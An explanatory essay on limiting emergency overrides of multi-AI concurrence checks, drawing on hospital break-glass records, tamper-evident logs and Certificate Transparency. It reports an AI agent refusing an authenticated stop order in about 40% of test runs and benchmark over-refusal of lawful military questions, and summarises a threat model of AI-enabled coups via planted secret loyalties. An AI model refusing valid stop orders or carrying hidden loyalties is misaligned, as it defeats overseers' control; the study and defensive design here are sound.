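# Limiting Emergency Overrides: Expiry Dates, Multiple Approvers, Ratification and Audit

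## What an override is and why it needs limits of its own

An emergency override is a built-in way to take an action that the normal rules would block or delay. Hospitals, banks, computer networks and governments have such overrides. A doctor can open the file of a patient who is not hers when that patient arrives unconscious, and a head of government can declare an emergency and act before parliament meets. The override holder is the person or body with the right to trigger an override.

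Overrides matter most where the normal rules restrict something dangerous. One such rule is a concurrence requirement, which allows a protected action only if several separate AI systems, or several people, agree to it. For example, an automated security force of drones and robots might act on an order only if three AI systems, from three different suppliers, all judge the order lawful. If an official orders the force to clear a square of protesters, and two systems approve but the third finds no legal basis, the force does not act.

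This force is hypothetical, but its design is ordinary. The *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (2022), a collection of engineering practices, describes a "multi-model decision maker" in which different models do the same task and the system accepts a result only if all of them, or in a looser variant a majority, return it. An operator may also review the outputs and make the final decision, so the catalogue's version already allows an override. Military automation is moving quickly. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported on a new US command that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had proposed only two months before. For now, US policy leaves it to a human to determine that the use of an autonomous weapon complies with the law of war, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*.

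### Why designers add an override

The first reason is that AI systems refuse orders they should accept. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 language models on 519 multiple-choice questions drawn from the law of war, the rules of engagement and the US military's ethics regulation. Every question had a correct answer grounded in doctrine, so any refusal was a mistake. The model that refused most often declined nine questions, or 1.7%. Words like "engage" and "hostile intent" seem to have caused some of these refusals by setting off filters against violent content. The refusals also tended to cluster in questions about high-consequence situations, such as when troops may open fire.

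Under a unanimity rule, a single refusal blocks the order. If three systems each wrongly refuse 1.7% of lawful orders, independently of one another, together they block 1 − 0.983³, or about 5%, of those orders. *SysAdmin* (2026), a test of power-seeking in AI agents, found a much higher refusal rate. The experimenters sent a security alert, with the correct authentication code, telling the agents to abandon their task. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 refused in about 40% of runs, calling the alert unverified and demanding signed credentials. The alert was an order to stop work, not to use force, but one system that refused emergency orders at that rate could block two in five valid ones.

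An outage in any one system stops the force just as a refusal does. If three systems each run 99% of the time and fail independently, all three run together only 97% of the time, which leaves the force idle for about eleven days a year. Sabotage is worse, because an attacker can freeze the whole force by disabling or corrupting just one system, and can choose when to do it. Some attacks are also over before three systems, or three people, have decided.

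Designers may also have a legal reason to include an override. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which does not yet apply, requires that people can override or reverse the output of a high-risk AI system. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) points out that the Act's drafters had a fairly bounded system in mind, a description that hardly fits several AI systems working together. The Act exempts systems that serve only military, defence or national security purposes, so this requirement could apply to a police force but not an army.

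US weapons policy allows an official to override a human check. Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons since 2012, requires senior officials to review certain autonomous weapons. According to Breaking Defense, the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive most of that review "in cases of urgent military need". Congress has since required the Secretary of Defense to notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of issuing a waiver, according to AGORA, a database of AI legislation. The notice must give the rationale, a description of the weapon and the waiver's expected duration. The waiver can take effect without the committees' consent.

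Outsiders have struggled to find out how often anyone uses this power. From the Pentagon's statements about the review, Breaking Defense could infer only that either no programme had met the criteria for review or any that did had received a waiver. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) describes the department as largely unforthcoming about how it applies the directive. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update to the rules within 90 days and a review every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*.

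### How the override sets the level of safety

Suppose that each of the three AI systems wrongly approves 5% of abusive orders, and that their errors are independent. All three approve the same abusive order with probability 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.000125, or 1 time in 8,000. Now let one official override them, and suppose that the official would abuse that power with a probability of 2%. An abusive order passes if the official forces it through, or if the official does not and all three systems err:

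P = 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.000125 ≈ 0.0201

That is about 2%, or 1 in 50, which is about 160 times the risk without the override. The AI systems now contribute very little to the overall risk. Adding a fourth system of the same quality would cut their joint error to 1 in 160,000 but lower the overall risk only from 2.01% to 2.00%. Halving the chance that the official abuses the override would halve the overall risk.

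The 2% figure is optimistic in one respect, because it depends on the override holder and the author of the abusive order being different people. If they are the same person, that person will presumably override every refusal, and the concurrence requirement won't stop any order they want carried out.

Both percentages are assumptions. The best models in *ARMOR 2025* answered 95.4% of questions correctly, but the questions were about written rules, and nobody was trying to mislead the models. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) asked 24 models for help with gaining or removing power. On average, the models refused 23.6% of requests in which the user would take power from someone else, and 41.3% when a whole society would lose it. These were chat requests for advice that didn't specify how the power would be gained or removed, so helping was not always wrong. Still, it would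 be rash to assume that an ordinary commercial model would refuse 95% of power grabs without special training.

The assumption of independence is weaker. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found a mean correlation of 0.77, whereas 0.1 to 0.3 is typical among human forecasters. Asking all three models was only marginally more informative than asking one. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often agree when both are wrong, and that this is more common among more accurate models. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), which used only 46 questions, found that OpenAI and Anthropic models gave some of the same wrong answers with high confidence. Safety engineers call the general problem common-cause failure, in which one event or influence makes several supposedly independent safeguards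 fail together.

In a simple model, the three systems share a single verdict in a fraction c of cases and err independently in the rest. Their joint error is then 0.05c + 0.000125(1 − c). If c were 0.77, all three would approve about 3.9% of abusive orders, or 1 in 26, and the systems would be a weaker barrier than the official. The two risks are equal when c is about 0.4, so the override is the larger risk only when the systems share fewer verdicts than that. Applying a correlation from forecasts to judgments about orders is guesswork, but even at c = 0.77 the override adds nearly two percentage points to the risk.

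### The concern about seizures of power

The worst order such a force could receive is to help someone take over the state. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe this danger in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They think the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of frontier AI projects, and that established democracies are also at risk. Their argument concerns AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence.

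The argument is that even a dictator needs soldiers to fight and civil servants to administer, and any of them may refuse an unlawful order. Coups are rare in mature democracies, on this account, because soldiers stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to do the same. Replacing these people with machines that obey one person would remove that check. The plotter would not need to automate the whole army, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions where the plotters could keep other units from intervening.

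A concurrence requirement is meant to restore the possibility that an order will be refused, and an unlimited override removes that possibility again. This is easiest to see through the three risk factors that Forethought identifies. The first is that AI systems might be openly loyal to one leader. A force that carries out whatever its override holder insists on is loyal to that person in practice, whatever its legal training. The second is that AI systems might have secret loyalties that a developer has planted and testers have missed. Having three suppliers offers some protection, but much less if all three used the same company's AI to build their products. The third is that a few people might have exclusive access to the most capable AI. They could use it to hack military systems, or to write legal justifications that persuade the AI systems that check orders, in which case they would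 not need the override at all.

Davidson and his co-authors propose that AI systems should follow the law and refuse to help anyone insert secret loyalties, and that no single person should control enough military AI to stage a coup. To prevent that, different officers could command different weapons, or several people could have to approve orders to large groups of weapons, with more approvers for bigger changes of objective and perhaps a court that can veto unlawful orders. They also recommend using several independent suppliers and a remote off-switch that does not depend on a neural network behaving as intended. More speculatively, they suggest that fully autonomous weapons should never fire on a country's own citizens.

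To enforce the rules, the report recommends training against misuse, audits for hidden loyalties, security that holds against senior executives, and red teams that try to break the whole arrangement. It also recommends sharing knowledge and access more widely, with legislators, auditors, employees, and in some cases the public.

The authors admit to significant uncertainty about which rules would be most effective, and they accept that a powerful leader could remove many of them. Rules inside a model also protect only where they apply. Under Anthropic's published constitution, its Claude models should refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks, but *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) cites the company's admission that some models for specialised uses do not fully fit that document. Giving a committee the final say is not a complete solution either. Forethought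 warns that if AI systems deferred fully to a committee, the committee itself could stage a coup.

The authors still expect the safeguards to lower the risk. They argue that a leader would find some of them hard to remove alone, since a government cannot by itself rewrite the terms of service for the AI it buys. They also suggest that many of the people who might seize power could be opportunists, who would act only if they had an easy chance. That may well be true of some plotters, though the report offers no data on it.

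An override without limits is still such a chance, however, and it is always available to whoever holds the override. A crisis makes the chance easier to take. Forethought expects less scrutiny in wartime or during a disaster, when heads of state may deploy AI systems under emergency powers, and using an override looks most reasonable at those times.

### The case against tight limits

An override is useless if nobody can use it in time. If one order in 10,000 is abusive, and three systems with the refusal rate above block 5% of lawful orders, they will block about 500 lawful orders for every abusive one attempted. Some of those 500 will be rescues or defences against a real attack. If the override holder must first reach two colleagues and a judge while an enemy jams communications, people may die because of a safeguard against abuse when nobody was attempting any.

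Limits that are too tight can also backfire. Forethought concedes that overly cautious rules could greatly reduce productivity, which makes them harder to introduce and easier for a power-seeking leader to remove. Staff who find the official process too slow may well create an unofficial one that keeps no record of who used it.

This is a strong argument, but counting orders is a poor way to measure harm. A force can usually repeat a delayed patrol, whereas a coup may be permanent because its leaders could use AI systems to stay in power indefinitely. The need for speed also varies with the action. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) suggests that shutting down some AI systems might require all their overseers to agree, while any one overseer might be able to shut down others. For a security force, it seems sensible to make stopping easier than shooting,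 though a plotter with a shutdown command could switch off the units that would have defended the government.

The argument does rule out relying only on limits that make the holder wait. Several available limits add little or no delay when the override is used.

### Five tools and three questions

- Break-glass access lets a user trigger an override at once, on the understanding that a tamper-evident log, in which others can detect later deletions or alterations, records the use for checking.
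- A sunset clause ends a power on a set date unless someone acts to renew it.
- An approval threshold requires at least k of n named approvers to consent.
- Ratification means that an override must stop unless an outside body, such as a parliament or a court, approves it.
- Post hoc review is an examination of an override after its use by someone other than the override holder.

For each tool, we need to ask what it stops, how much delay it adds, and what anyone has measured. The last question is the hardest to answer for AI because nearly all the measurements come from hospitals, computing, finance, constitutional law and public audit. In those fields, the override holders were people who could lose their careers, and the actions they forced through were mostly much slower than a drone's.

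## Break-glass access: immediate use, checked later

Break-glass access takes its name from the fire alarm behind a pane of glass. Anyone can break the pane in a second, but the broken glass shows that somebody did. The computer version likewise needs nobody's permission, so it suits situations in which a few minutes' wait could kill someone. Most of the evidence on it comes from hospitals, where staff usually use it to get to a patient's file or a drug.

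### One use from start to finish

Suppose an emergency doctor treating an unconscious man wants to see his psychiatric notes, which the hospital restricts to psychiatric staff.

1. The system blocks her request. A warning on the screen states that she can override the block, for which purposes, and that someone will check.
2. She gives a reason, either by picking one from a list or by typing her own.
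3. She proves who she is again, with a password, card or fingerprint. She has already logged in, but a colleague could be using her screen.
4. The system opens this man's notes, to her alone and for a short time. Everything else stays closed.
5. An alert goes to someone else, such as a privacy officer, and perhaps to the patient.
6. A log records her name, the time, her reason and what she read. The first entry should reach the log before the notes open, so that a crash cannot leave a use without a trace, and she must not be able to edit it.
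7. Within days, a reviewer compares the log with other evidence, such as the list of admissions, and asks her to explain anything that doesn't match.

The second and third steps might take her half a minute, and the rest take none of her time unless the reviewer has questions. None of the steps stops a doctor who is willing to lie, so the protection depends on her expecting the lie to be discovered. If nobody does the last step, the others provide little protection.

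Break-glass access is therefore a weak safeguard against irreversible harm. A nurse knows that the hospital can discipline them for reading a neighbour's file. But a commander who overrides three AI systems to arrest the members of a parliament may expect to control the reviewers by the time they open the log.

### Who, how much and why

Norway's national auditor, Riksrevisjonen, tested the record systems of 16 departments in four large hospital trusts in 2014. Its report, *Styring og kontroll av tilgang til helseopplysninger i elektroniske pasientjournaler*, describes how staff had ordinary access to the files of patients under active treatment in their own area. They could open other files with two kinds of override, both of which required a reason. One opened the files of patients who had left, had not yet arrived or were on another ward. The other was for emergencies and opened any patient's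 file across physical, psychiatric and addiction care.

Two of the trusts used the emergency override. One generally kept it for doctors, while the University Hospital of North Norway also gave it to nurses, secretaries and care assistants. Giving it to more staff may be reasonable, since the only person free at three in the morning may be a nurse, but it also gives more people the chance to misuse it. A hospital could reduce that risk by limiting the right to people who are on duty.

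The same hospital's overrides gave access to too many people. When one employee used the first kind of override, the patient's file also became available to other staff in physical and psychiatric care for 24 hours. Most of them had nothing to do with the patient, and none of them had to give a reason. A security force would make the same mistake if overriding one refusal switched off the AI checks for every order that day. An override should cover only the order that the AI systems refused.

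All four trusts asked for a reason, but their systems accepted any word or character, including a full stop. Staff could also choose a reason from a list, but they said the options fitted their work poorly. Riksrevisjonen concluded that the trusts had little basis for checking whether anyone had needed access.

It helps if an override asks for a reason that someone can check. In 2017 RaDonda Vaught, an American nurse, used a drug cabinet's override to look for the sedative Versed and typed "VE", as Taylor (2023) recounts in *Limit Use of ADC Overrides to Keep Patients Safe*. The patient received vecuronium, which paralyses the muscles, and died. A court later convicted Vaught of two felonies. Patient Safety Solutions' *Patient Safety Tip of the Week* criticised the cabinet's warning as too vague because it stated only that the drug should be for urgent orders. It argued that the warning should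 have asked the nurse to confirm that the patient was on a ventilator or about to be.

Almost any nurse in a hurry would confirm that an order is urgent. She can see at the bedside whether a patient has a breathing tube, and a reviewer can verify it later. For the security force, "imminent threat" would be a vague reason. "Shots reported at the north gate at 14:05" would be much better, and a computer could compare it with the emergency call log before releasing the order.

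Without re-authentication, the log may name the wrong person. *Nurses´ perceptions of automated dispensing cabinets* (Metsämuuronen et al., 2020) surveyed Finnish nurses who used computerised drug cabinets. Of 52 operating-theatre nurses, 49 agreed that colleagues took medicines every day while someone else was logged in, as did 14 of 29 intensive-care nurses. A password prompt would not prevent this where staff lend each other user names and passwords, as they had in two of the four Norwegian trusts, but a card or fingerprint is harder to lend.

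Designers also have to decide who gets the alert. In Australia's national health record system, described below, each override automatically notifies the agency that runs the system, and patients can ask for a text message or email as well. Both recipients are outside the clinic. An alert that goes only to the user's own manager is of little use if the manager asked for the override, which could easily happen in a security force.

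### Testing the path before an emergency

An override that fails in an emergency is worse than none, because people's plans depend on it. The Norwegian auditors met a nurse who had one of the overrides, but neither she nor her two managers knew it. A drill would have revealed that. Drills can also uncover expired passwords, broken card readers and alerts addressed to people who have left the organization.

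Changes to the override also need testing. One American hospital system decided to make nurses type five characters of a drug's name before an override, which should prevent mistakes like the one with "VE". According to American Nurse's *Successful implementation of a five-character override in automatic dispensing cabinets*, the project team first held focus groups with nurses, ran user tests and found that overrides were most common in the recovery unit, the emergency department and the special procedures unit.

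Drills should use dummy records. Some Australian clinics and pharmacies told their regulator that they had used the real emergency function to train staff, which the law does not allow. Drills on real records also add log entries that reviewers must tell apart from genuine emergencies.

### Australia's My Health Record

My Health Record is an online summary of a patient's conditions, medicines and test results, and nine in ten Australians have one. Patients can set a code so that only the clinics they choose can read it. Healthcare providers can override the code with an "emergency access" function. The function is for serious threats to a person when getting the patient's consent is unreasonable or impracticable, and for serious threats to public health or safety. The Australian Digital Health Agency, which runs the system, rated the function's inherent privacy risk as very high.

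The Australian National Audit Office (ANAO) examined the system in 2019. Providers had used emergency access 80 times in July 2018 and 205 times in March 2019, when it made up about 0.1% of all access to the system. Some growth was to be expected because the government had meanwhile created a record for everyone who did not opt out. More surprisingly, only 8.2% of the uses involved a record with access controls to override.

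In the other 91.8%, the patient had set no such controls, so the override showed staff nothing beyond what they could normally see. Those uses were unnecessary, but they do not prove abuse, because many may have come from people pressing the wrong button. ANAO took the figure as a sign that staff needed more training. Only 0.1% of all records had an access code, so restricted records appeared among the overrides about 80 times as often as chance would predict. Some staff were evidently using the function to get past a restriction, whether or not they had a good reason.

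The follow-up was the weakest part. The agency asked for a written explanation of every use and kept detailed records of the replies. Some providers never answered, and some of the answers suggested a possible breach of the law. The agency and the providers were both legally required to report possible breaches to the Information Commissioner, who regulates privacy, but neither had reported any of these cases by the time of the audit. The agency's written procedure for monitoring the uses did not cover what to do with the replies. The agency agreed to review its approach.

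Use of emergency access kept growing, and providers used it 6,557 times in 2022, or about 546 times a month. The regulator then surveyed 150 general practices and 150 pharmacies that, according to the agency's logs, had used the function at least once that year. OAIC's *Handling of personal information* (2024) reports that 272 of the 300 replied, at least in part.

Of the 222 sites that answered when asked how often they had used emergency access in 2022, 145 (65%) said never. Only 37 gave the right number. Just 28% of respondents said they recorded each use, and all but one of those records appeared incomplete when the regulator compared them with the agency's. Fewer than 13% reviewed their access logs, and more than half of the sites that reviewed their records had no schedule for doing so. Of the 89 sites with a written policy on keeping records of emergency access, almost half kept none.

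The most common stated reason, from 95 sites, was a serious threat to a patient whose consent they could not reasonably obtain, which is what the function is for. Another 65 sites said the patient had consented, in which case the patient could presumably have given them the code. Only 14 sites gave nothing but unauthorised reasons. Sixteen sites said they had found possible or actual misuse. Six of them said they had told the agency, and five said they had told the regulator, which could confirm only three of those five reports.

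These answers probably understate misuse, because most of the sites did not know what their own staff had done. The regulator also chose the sample partly to include sites with a high privacy risk, and it had no power to assess public hospitals in this way. Still, it seems clear that the sites were not checking their own staff's use. The regulator could find that out only because the agency kept a separate log of every use. If the sites had kept the only records, most of the 6,557 uses might have left no record that anyone would check.

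A security force would be unlikely to forget overriding an AI refusal, since armed drones would have moved as a result. The lack of awareness at a busy pharmacy is therefore a poor comparison. The unanswered letters are more relevant, because an agency that could not get replies from pharmacists would probably do no better with generals unless failing to reply had a consequence, such as losing the override.

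### Does asking for a reason change behaviour?

The closest thing to a before-and-after trial comes from a Portuguese hospital. By law, only certain specialists may read genetic test reports, but the hospital's record system did not enforce this until May 2009. It then introduced a warning that explained the law, and required anyone outside the authorised group to give a reason before continuing. Ferreira, Farinha and colleagues (2013), in *Log Analysis of Human Computer Interactions Regarding Break The Glass Accesses*, compared the logs from before and after the change.

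In the 18 months before the change, people outside the group opened genetic reports 842 times. In the 44 months after it, they tried 5,608 times. When the pop-up window appeared, they went ahead in 3,071 cases (55%) and gave up in 2,537 (45%). Successful unauthorised openings rose from about 47 a month to about 70, but the number of genetic reports the hospital stored also rose, from 2,875 to 7,774. Relative to the number of reports, unauthorised openings fell by a bit under half.

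There was no comparison hospital, so other changes may explain part of the fall. The 45% is also based on attempts, not people. The three heaviest users of the override also gave up often, and Ferreira and colleagues suspected that some users closed the window and tried again.

A reviewer could learn little from the reasons users gave. Users could choose "urgency", choose a statement that they belonged or should belong to the authorised group, or write their own reason. Urgency accounted for 40% of the choices. Of the three heaviest users, one chose urgency 134 times, another claimed membership of the group 131 times, and the third typed 124 times that he or she had ordered the test. Six answers were blank, although the system was supposed to require a reason.

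### Overrides of medicine cabinets

Computerised drug cabinets on hospital wards are a closer parallel to a concurrence requirement. Normally, a nurse can take out a drug only after a pharmacist has reviewed the doctor's order, so a second person has to agree. The override lets the nurse take out the drug without the pharmacist's review.

In *Evaluation of Medications Removed from Automated Dispensing Machines Using the Override Function*, Miller, Shah and colleagues reviewed all 59 overrides at an American psychiatric hospital over three months in 2006. In this small sample, 50 overrides were appropriate and nine, about one in seven, involved errors such as the wrong drug, the wrong dose or no documented order from a doctor.

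Nurses also skipped other checks when they used the override. They normally scanned the barcodes on the drug and on the patient's armband 97% of the time, but during overrides they scanned the drug 63% of the time and the armband 58%. The emergency may explain this, since it is hard to scan an armband on someone who is fighting. Whatever the cause, the other safeguards were weaker when the override had already removed one. Anyone who designs an override for a security force should expect its other checks to be less reliable in a crisis too.

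After the review, the hospital shortened the list of drugs available by override and required nurses to select a medical reason first. Miller and colleagues did not measure whether either change worked. *Implementation of Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP) Initiatives*, a later study at a US veterans' hospital, measured three other changes in a surgical intensive care unit over 60 weeks. It found that one-to-one teaching for nurses significantly reduced overrides. A restricted list of drugs had no significant effect, and neither did limits on nurses' access, except on overrides for one form of the opioid fentanyl. The monthly override rate for all medicines fell from 7.63% to 2.90% towards the end of the study. Because the study covered only one unit and the changes overlapped, it's hard to be sure how much of the fall came from the teaching.

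None of these cabinet studies tested a witness requirement. The professional guidance *Implement strategies to improve dispensing safety* recommends that a second health worker check high-risk drugs that a nurse removes by override. The hospital in the vecuronium case required no such check. A second person might well have noticed the wrong name on the vial, but this is a guess about one case.

### When the exception becomes routine

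The Norwegian researchers Røstad and Edsberg (2006), in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, analysed the access logs of a hospital record system that made heavy use of overrides. They found that the overrides were too frequent and widespread to count as exceptions. The log was so large, and so many of the reasons given were stock phrases or uninformative, that searching it for misuse was not feasible. Yeng, Nweke and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice*, cite a Norwegian case in which staff had opened about half of some 100,000 records by authorising themselves.

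Eight years after Røstad and Edsberg's study, none of the four Norwegian trusts was systematically checking its logs on its own initiative. The few checks they made mostly followed patients' requests. Riksrevisjonen thought a trust would discover snooping almost by chance.

Rare overrides stand out, and a reviewer can ask about every one. Once overrides are common, the reviewer has to find the bad one among hundreds that look the same. Colleagues also stop wondering why someone has used the override again, so a snooper can escape notice by giving the usual reason.

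The security force from the earlier example would have this problem from its first day, because its three AI systems would wrongly block about 500 of every 10,000 lawful orders. Suppose the override holder forces all of these through, along with one abusive order. A reviewer with time to investigate 50 overrides has only a 10% chance of looking at the abusive one, and she might not recognise it as abusive if she did. If each system wrongly refused 0.1% of lawful orders instead of 1.7%, about 30 would need an override, and she could investigate every one.

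Software might help the reviewer choose which accesses to check. Yeng and colleagues tested several machine-learning methods for spotting suspicious access and reported very high precision for some of them. However, they used simulated logs, and real abusers would presumably try to make their access look normal.

### Fixing the ordinary rules

The better remedy is to find out why people keep using the override and change the ordinary rules so that they don't need to. Most reasons in the Norwegian log were useless, but Røstad and Edsberg found that the informative ones showed what staff needed and where a new rule could provide it. Røstad's doctoral thesis, *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009), concluded that access rules should follow the way care actually proceeds, from one ward or specialist to the next.

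In the Portuguese log, for example, about half of the reasons that users typed themselves said that they were treating the patient and had ordered the test. A rule that lets doctors read the results of tests they have ordered would remove many of those overrides, though parliament might have to change the law first.

Sometimes the ordinary process works but people have stopped trusting it. *Automated dispensing cabinet overrides* (Paterson, Manning, Schmidt and colleagues, 2022) examined a children's emergency department in the United States. According to a review, *Benefits and challenges associated with implementation and ongoing use* (Jung, Walsh and colleagues, 2025), about 27% of the overrides there were unnecessary because the pharmacist had approved the drug by the time the nurse gave it. Skipping the check had saved those nurses no time. Teaching may be enough for cases like these,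 as it apparently was at the veterans' hospital.

However, a low number of overrides can also mean that ordinary access is too broad. St. Olavs Hospital in Trondheim never used the emergency override, but its ordinary access was unusually broad, and physiotherapists, nutritionists and pharmacists in physical medicine could read psychiatric files without giving a reason. A security force could similarly make overrides very rare by training its AI systems to approve nearly everything, but the systems would then be useless. Anyone who adjusts the systems to reduce wrongful refusals has to test that they still refuse abusive orders.

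The number of overrides can also fall because staff go around the system. In 2012, overrides for which Portuguese staff typed their own reason fell by almost 60% compared with the two previous years. Ferreira and colleagues could not tell whether staff had stopped looking at reports they did not need or had found another way to see them, such as on paper.

### The objection from doctors

The American Medical Association (AMA), which represents US doctors, thinks some hospitals use break-glass warnings far too widely. Many hospital employees are also patients where they work, and some hospitals put a warning on the files of all employees and their close relatives. The AMA's *Are “Break-the-Glass” functions required for employee EHR access?* points out that US privacy law does not require this. It argues that the extra steps take clinicians' time away from patients, so hospitals should add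 the warning only for employees who ask for it.

The association gives no figures for the time lost or for the snooping that the warnings prevent. Its argument still fits the evidence from Norway, because people learn to click through a warning that appears on thousands of ordinary files. But if patients have to request protection, few may get it. In Australia, where any patient can set an access code, one in a thousand records had a code. Some of the other patients surely didn't mind who read their files, but many had probably never heard of the option.

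The protesters in the square need protection but have no say in how the security force handles its orders, so the designers have to choose which orders need the agreement of all three AI systems. If they include routine patrols and deliveries, the override holder will soon be overriding refusals every day. It would be wiser to save the requirement, and the override that goes with it, for orders that could hurt or detain people.

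## Logs that cannot be altered unnoticed

Break-glass access works only if the record of each use survives until someone reads it. The doctor in the earlier example could not edit the hospital's log, but the staff who run the database might be able to. In a security force, those staff may answer to the override holder. A tamper-evident log lets outsiders discover that staff have deleted an entry, though it can't stop them from deleting it.

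### Hashes and hash chains

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint of a piece of data. SHA-256, a widely used method, turns a file of any size into 32 bytes. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single comma gives a completely different one. Tamper-evident logs depend on the assumption that nobody can find two files with the same hash.

In a hash chain, each link is the hash of the previous link and the new entry together. Real hashes are too long to work out by hand, so this example uses two-digit ones. It combines two numbers by multiplying the first by 3 and the second by 7, adding the results and keeping the last two digits. If four override entries have the fingerprints 12, 47, 54 and 31, the chain starts at 12. The second link is 3 × 12 + 7 × 47 = 365, which becomes 65. Combining 65 with 54 gives 73, and combining 73 with 31 gives 36.

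If the operator of the log later rewrites the second entry, so that its fingerprint changes from 47 to 22, the last link changes from 36 to 61. The operator can recompute the whole chain, so only someone who wrote down 36 can tell that the history has changed. The operator therefore has to sign the latest link and give it to outsiders to keep. A cheat could quickly find false entries that still end on 36 because the links have only two digits, but the search would be hopeless with 32-byte links.

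Chains are slow to check because an auditor has to work through every later entry to confirm that an old one belongs to the chain. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) estimated that a chain might need 800 megabytes of data to prove that one event was in a log of 80 million. The paper's tree-based design needed three kilobytes.

### Merkle trees and their proofs

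A Merkle tree combines the fingerprints in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on until one number is left. That number is the root. With the same four entries and the same toy rule, the tree looks like this:

```
               48  (root)
             /    \
           65      79
          /  \    /  \
        12   47  54   31
        1st  2nd 3rd  4th entry
```

An inclusion proof shows that a particular entry is in the log. Suppose a member of parliament holds the root, 48, and wants to check the third override. She computes its fingerprint, 54, from the text of the entry, and the operator sends her the numbers 31 and 65. She combines 54 with 31 to get 79, and then 65 with 79 to get 48. The result matches her root, so the entry is in the log, and she didn't need to see the other three entries.

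A consistency proof shows that a newer log extends an older one without changing it. When the log had three entries, its root was 73, the combination of 65 and 54. An auditor who kept that root now receives the new root, 48, and the operator sends him 65, 54 and 31. He combines 65 with 54 to get 73, the old root. He then combines 54 with 31 to get 79, and 65 with 79 to get 48, the new root. The same 65 and 54 produced both roots, so the first three entries are unchanged. With real hashes, an operator who had rewritten one of those entries could not find numbers that give both roots.

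*RFC 9162* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling), a specification for public logs of website certificates, defines both proofs for logs of any length. It also requires one byte in front of entries and a different byte in front of inner nodes before hashing, so that nobody can pass off an inner node as an entry.

An inclusion proof needs about one hash for each level of the tree, or log₂(n) hashes for n entries. A log of 1,048,576 entries has 20 levels, so the proof takes 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes. A consistency proof for the same log takes at most 21 hashes, or 672 bytes. Doubling the number of entries adds one hash to the inclusion proof.

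A security force with 30 overrides a year could manage with a simple chain. The tree becomes useful if the log also records every ordinary order, or if each drone has to check a proof before it acts.

### Two versions of the same log

A dishonest operator can get round these proofs by keeping two logs. Suppose the override holder orders the arrest of an opposition leader. The operator records the override in the log shown to the drones but omits it from the log shown to parliament. Each log only adds entries and never changes old ones, so every proof from either log is valid. Engineers call this a split view. Laurie and colleagues left the problem unsolved and concluded that users had to treat each log as a trusted third party.

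Outsiders can detect this by comparing the signed roots they have received. If parliament and the drones' manufacturer hold different roots for the same number of entries, both signed by the operator, they have proof of cheating that the operator cannot deny. Crosby and Wallach proposed that users send every signed root to auditors, at least one of whom must be incorruptible.

Newer systems give this job to witnesses, outside services that each store the last root they received. When the log grows, the operator sends each witness the new root and a consistency proof. The witness adds its own signature only if the proof is valid. *Building a Transparent Keyserver* describes a service Valsorda built for looking up people's encryption keys. Its users accept a root only if at least two of three named witnesses have signed it.

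The number of corrupt witnesses an operator needs to keep two logs depends on how many signatures each log must carry. Under a two-of-three rule, the two logs need four signatures in total. There are only three witnesses, so at least one must sign both logs, and one corrupt witness is enough. If parliament insists on all three signatures while the drones accept two, the operator needs two corrupt witnesses. In general, if the drones require k signatures out of n and the auditors require m, the operator needs at least k + m − n corrupt witnesses.

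Witnesses must also be independent of the operator and of one another. One of the three witnesses in Valsorda's service belongs to Geomys, his own organisation, which also runs the service. By the arithmetic above, Geomys would need no outside accomplice to deceive users who accept any two signatures. That may be acceptable in a demonstration, but it would be a serious flaw in an override log. Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* describes 15 witness devices held by trusted custodians. It calls for more independent operators, because a single team operates all 15 and the network's credibility still depends on that team. A court, an opposition party and a foreign university would be better witnesses for a security force's log than three offices of the defence ministry.

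### The record of Certificate Transparency

The best field evidence on public logs comes from the web. When a browser connects to a bank's website, it checks a certificate in which a certification authority vouches that the server belongs to the bank. Browsers trust many authorities, and a careless or hacked one can issue a certificate for a site that has never dealt with it. In 2011, attackers used the keys of a Dutch authority, DigiNotar, to issue hundreds of false certificates. According to Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025), that attack prompted the creation of Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs built on Merkle trees. Many browsers now reject a certificate unless it comes with signed receipts from at least two logs.

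The logs had an early success in 2015. On 14 September, a brand of the American company Symantec issued a pre-certificate (the notice an authority files before issuing the certificate itself) for google.com. Google had not requested it. Four days later, Somogyi and Eijdenberg (2015) reported in *Improved Digital Certificate Security* that Google had found it in the public logs. It came from an internal test at Symantec and was valid for only one day, and Google had no reason to think users had been at risk.

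Symantec then investigated itself and, after what it called an "exhaustive review", reported 23 improper test certificates (Wilson, 2015, *Symantec Test Cert Misissuance Incident*). *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (Sleevi, 2015) describes how Google searched the logs and found several more within minutes. Symantec looked again and found that its first count had covered less than 1% of the total. On 12 October it announced another 164 certificates covering 76 domains, plus 2,458 for domains that had never been registered.

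The certificates for unregistered domains put no existing website at risk, but the practice lasted more than six years, from April 2009 to September 2015, according to Mozilla's *CA/Symantec Issues*. Chrome had required logging only since January 2015, and only for one premium class of certificate. Sleevi thought wider logging might have exposed the problem sooner.

Google required Symantec to log all its new certificates from June 2016, and Mozilla went on to document a long list of other failings. Browser makers then agreed to stop trusting Symantec's certificates in stages, with Firefox due to finish in October 2018. A certificate authority can sell little if browsers don't trust it, so this was a much stronger sanction than the letters that Australian clinics left unanswered.

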